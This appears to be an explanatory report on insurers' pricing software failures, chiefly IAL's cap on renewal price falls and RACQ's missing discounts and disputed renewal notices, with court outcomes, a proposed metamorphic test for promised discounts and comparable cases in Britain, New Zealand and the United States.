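Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), an IAG company, sells motor, home, boat and caravan insurance under the NRMA brand. In 2014 it was simplifying its discounts, and some customers stood to get much larger ones. To protect its revenue, IAL limited how far a renewal price could fall from one year to the next, using what was known as a cup. The Federal Court of Australia explained how the cup worked in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023).

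Suppose a customer paid A$1,000 last year, this year's premium before discounts is also A$1,000, and the customer has earned 20% off. The price should be A$800, but if the limit allows a fall of only 10% from last year's price, the lowest permitted price is A$900. The software then raises the premium before discounts to A$1,125 and takes off 20%, which gives A$900. The customer has earned a discount of A$200 and receives only A$100, but the renewal document shows a discount of A$225.

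Some of IAL's staff realised that a customer who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. The software also used the previous year's inflated premium in some later calculations, so a customer could keep paying too much after the limit had stopped applying.

Between March 2014 and September 2019, the limit affected 705,000 policies about 1.8 million times. The customers, in about 611,000 groups of one or more people, missed out on A$60 million in discounts before taxes, or about A$34 each time the limit applied. On average, their prices were less than 6% too high. The reference-model check in the earlier motor example would not have caught a typical case, because it flags only prices that are at least 57% too high.

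The project team that developed the limit knew what it did, so IAL did not need a more sensitive check. Other staff raised concerns about its effect, and IAL had several opportunities between 2014 and 2016 to remove it. The control that failed was the approval of the tariff. None of the committees that first approved the limit directly considered whether customers would be able to see its effect on their discounts, and nobody told the board.

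On 14 May 2019 an external service provider that had met the same problem at another insurer alerted IAL. IAL investigated, reported the matter to ASIC on 9 September and removed the limit from 26 September. At the average rate over the whole period, the limit would have affected about 120,000 more renewals between the alert and its removal. The Federal Court of Australia found that the provider, not IAL, had identified the issue, although IAG's *ASIC civil penalty Federal Court judgment* calls the failure "self-identified".

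The court ordered IAL to pay A$40 million. It could penalise only conduct since October 2015, which had cost customers A$35 million before taxes. By March 2023 IAL had also repaid around A$60 million to customers affected since 2014, according to ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023).

IAL argued that nobody had suggested its premiums were excessive by any objective measure, and that its mistake was failing to disclose the limit. The court accepted that IAL had not intended to mislead anyone, but also that it had deliberately designed the limit to reduce discounts. The rating engine was therefore working as IAL intended, and would have passed a test against IAL's approved rules.

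### RACQ's missing discounts and disputed notices

RACQ promised in its documents that discounts would apply to the whole premium. But for most optional covers, its software discounted only the standard cover and then added the optional cover at full price. For example, a customer with a 20% discount who bought standard cover priced at A$1,000 and optional cover priced at A$100 should pay A$880 but would pay A$900.

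In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RACQ Insurance Limited* (2023), the Federal Court found that 458,746 customers had not received A$86.5 million in discounts between February 2017 and March 2022, an average of about A$189 each. RACQ agreed to refunds going back to March 2015, which it expected to cost about A$162 million including taxes and interest. The court also imposed a A$10 million penalty.

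Unlike at IAL, there was no evidence that any RACQ employee knew about the fault before November 2021. RACQ had missed at least three chances to detect it between 2012 and 2021, and the court blamed weak controls on its documents' legal compliance. RACQ found no customer complaints about the missing discounts, even after the failure became public in June 2022. It discovered the fault within weeks of ASIC's call for reviews, which suggests that the regulator prompted the discovery, though the court made no such finding.

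A second RACQ case, which began in September 2025, concerns renewal notices that compared the new price with a "last period premium". That figure was the price RACQ had originally offered for the previous period, ignoring any later change. *RACQ defends "misleading" renewal notices in court* (Wood, 2026) describes a notice that showed a rise of 1.5%, from A$6,930.55 to A$7,033.57. The customer had paid a little over A$5,000, so the real increase was close to 40%.

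ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025) alleges that RACQ sent 573,407 misleading notices and reminders between September 2019 and December 2024. According to ASIC, several staff knew before the launch that the comparison figure in the notices would leave out later changes. Two days after the first notice went out, a customer complained that the comparison was "very misleading". Other customers also complained, including one to the acting chief executive. RACQ had committees for spotting common themes in complaints, but ASIC alleges that the issue did not reach them until November 2024, after a customer had gone to the media. RACQ changed the notices the next month.

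RACQ denies that the notices were misleading. According to Wood, it says that the prices it charged were always correct and that an ordinary policyholder would have understood the comparison. It also says that about 70% of the disputed renewal certificates overstated the earlier price, mostly by less than A$200. In April 2026, the judge sent the case to mediation and decided to hear liability separately from any penalty (Federal Court of Australia, *Order*, 2026). Evidence was due by late August.

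If ASIC's account is right, this is the clearest case of a warning that failed to reach anyone who would act on it. A customer noticed the problem almost at once, but RACQ took more than five years to change its notices. Sending every complaint about a new price display to the display's designer might have shortened that delay, whereas a better statistical check would not have.

### What has changed since the review

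All 11 insurers have built or are building a central list of their pricing promises. They have also revised 115 policy documents and more than 530 web pages and other promotional items, and are correcting their pricing software. ASIC expects some errors to continue and wants to judge progress by how long each one lasts and how much the insurer has to repay. Those are better measures than the number of reported errors, which can rise simply because insurers are searching harder.

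ASIC has also sued two IAG companies, alleging that they misled home insurance customers about loyalty discounts because they may have raised premiums before applying the discounts (ASIC 2023). The companies renewed more than a million of the policies in question between 2017 and 2022. The law firm Allens' survey of enforcement, *In the eye of the storm* (2025), lists this case and a similar one against QBE as still before the courts in November 2025.

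ASIC has also scrutinised people's discretion over discounts. Its later review of car insurance found that more than 30% of consumers who contacted their insurer negotiated a lower premium without reducing their cover, according to Mondaq's *ASIC Puts Motor Vehicle Premium Transparency Under The Spotlight*. ASIC wants clear rules and oversight for such discounts because similar customers can otherwise pay different prices. Kennedys' *ASIC's 2027 Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that the regulator's priorities for 2027 include harm from poorly implemented AI and automated systems.

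### A simple test for a promised discount

One test would have exposed the faults in the three worked examples. The insurer prices the same customer with and without a discount d, and checks that

price with discount = (1 − d) × price without discount

This is a metamorphic test, like changing one answer on a live quote.

| Example | Discount | Price without discount | Price promised | Price charged |
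|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor applied after the discount | 10% | A$100 | A$90 | A$95 |
| IAL's limit on price falls | 20% | A$1,000 | A$800 | A$900 |
| RACQ's optional cover | 20% | A$1,100 | A$880 | A$900 |

The second fault was that IAL raised the premium because the customer had a large discount, and only then applied the discount. A tester who checked only the order of the steps would have missed this, because IAL applied its discounts last, consistent with ASIC's recommendation to apply them after the floor. Removing the discount from the test customer reveals the adjustment, as the premium before discounts falls from A$1,125 to A$1,000.

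The test works only if the tester takes d from what the insurer told its customers. At IAL and RACQ, the internal rules differed from the published promise, so a price could follow those rules and still break the promise. A central list of promises is therefore useful to validators as well as to the legal team. The tester also has to include customers whose prices trigger the floor or limit, and some with optional covers, because a thousand ordinary customers with standard cover could all pass even if the promise were broken for others.

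An insurer that wants a minimum premium to apply even after discounts has to tell customers that they may not get the full discount. ASIC doubts that a line such as "minimum premiums may apply" at the bottom of a web page is enough.

### Britain, New Zealand and the United States

In Britain, the FCA fined a group of companies that included Lloyds Bank General Insurance more than £90 million in 2021 because the language in their home insurance renewal letters between 2009 and 2017 was not clear and fair. The fine concerned a failure of communication and does not show that the rating engine malfunctioned.

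Direct Line's case is closer to a software fault. The insurer misapplied the British rule on renewal prices, which took effect in January 2022, and in 2023 agreed to repay the customers it had overcharged, at an expected cost of about £30 million. An insurer can test for this fault by repricing a sample of renewing customers as new customers. The fault became public within two years of the rule's start, much sooner than the failures at IAL and RACQ, perhaps because the rule was new and the regulator was watching how firms applied it.

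In New Zealand, courts have penalised several insurers, including Vero and AA Insurance, for failing to apply multi-policy discounts they had promised customers. Such a discount depends on the software linking policies held by the same customer. A reviewer who reads one quote cannot see that the customer has a second policy, so the insurer has to search all its customer records for policies that should have been linked.

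Even in American states that approve rates in advance, customers can still be charged a different price. California's insurance commissioner fined the motor insurer Mercury $27.6 million in 2015 because its agents had added fees to the approved premiums in about 180,000 sales between 1999 and 2004. Reviewing the filed rates could not have revealed those fees.

### Who found the faults, and how late

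| Case | Time until someone raised it | Who raised it | Control that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL's limit on price falls | 5 years 2 months | An outside service provider, though staff already knew | Approval of the tariff |
| RACQ's optional covers | At least 6 years 8 months | RACQ, soon after the regulator's call for reviews | Comparison of prices with policy documents |
| RACQ's renewal notices (alleged) | 2 days | A customer, though staff already knew | Escalation of complaints |
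| Missing multi-policy codes at an unnamed insurer | Not published | The insurer, while reviewing calls | Test of the rating engine |

The times for IAL and the second RACQ case depend on what counts as discovery. IAL's project team understood the limit before it went live, but the information took five years to reach someone who treated it as a fault. ASIC also found a few other cases in which insurers had recognised a probable failure earlier and done little or nothing about it.

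Four cases are too few to rank customers, staff, auditors and regulators by how well they find faults, and ASIC did not publish who first noticed each of the 600 suspected failures. Even so, no internal auditor appears among those who raised the four faults. The outside service provider had seen the same mechanism cause trouble elsewhere, an advantage that IAL's own staff lacked. ASIC criticised insurers for not checking their own prices after competitors announced refunds, and such a check costs little compared with waiting for a regulator.

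These cases provide little evidence about how well insurers detect bad predictions, because almost all of them concern discounts, fees or the way software applied a rule. An investigator can prove that a customer was owed a 10% discount and received 5%, but a customer has no document to prove that their expected claim frequency should be 0.08 instead of 0.10. None of the failures described here involved a machine-learning model that mispredicted claims, but this is weak evidence that such models price correctly, because their errors are among the hardest for an outsider to prove.

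Nobody can calculate from the public record what share of pricing faults insurers catch before they do harm. Suppose ten faults at an insurer become public after years of overcharging. Its staff would have caught 99% of the known faults if they had stopped another 990 before they did any harm, but only 50% if they had stopped another ten. The public would see the same ten failures in both cases, and neither percentage would include faults that nobody had found.

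Undercharging is missing for a different reason. ASIC reviewed whether customers had received the discounts they were promised, so an insurer that gave too large a discount had nothing to refund. Customers who pay too little rarely complain, and the loss falls on the insurer. An insurer that finds it has been charging drivers £475 instead of £561 can correct the factor and honour the policies it has sold without disclosing the mistake.
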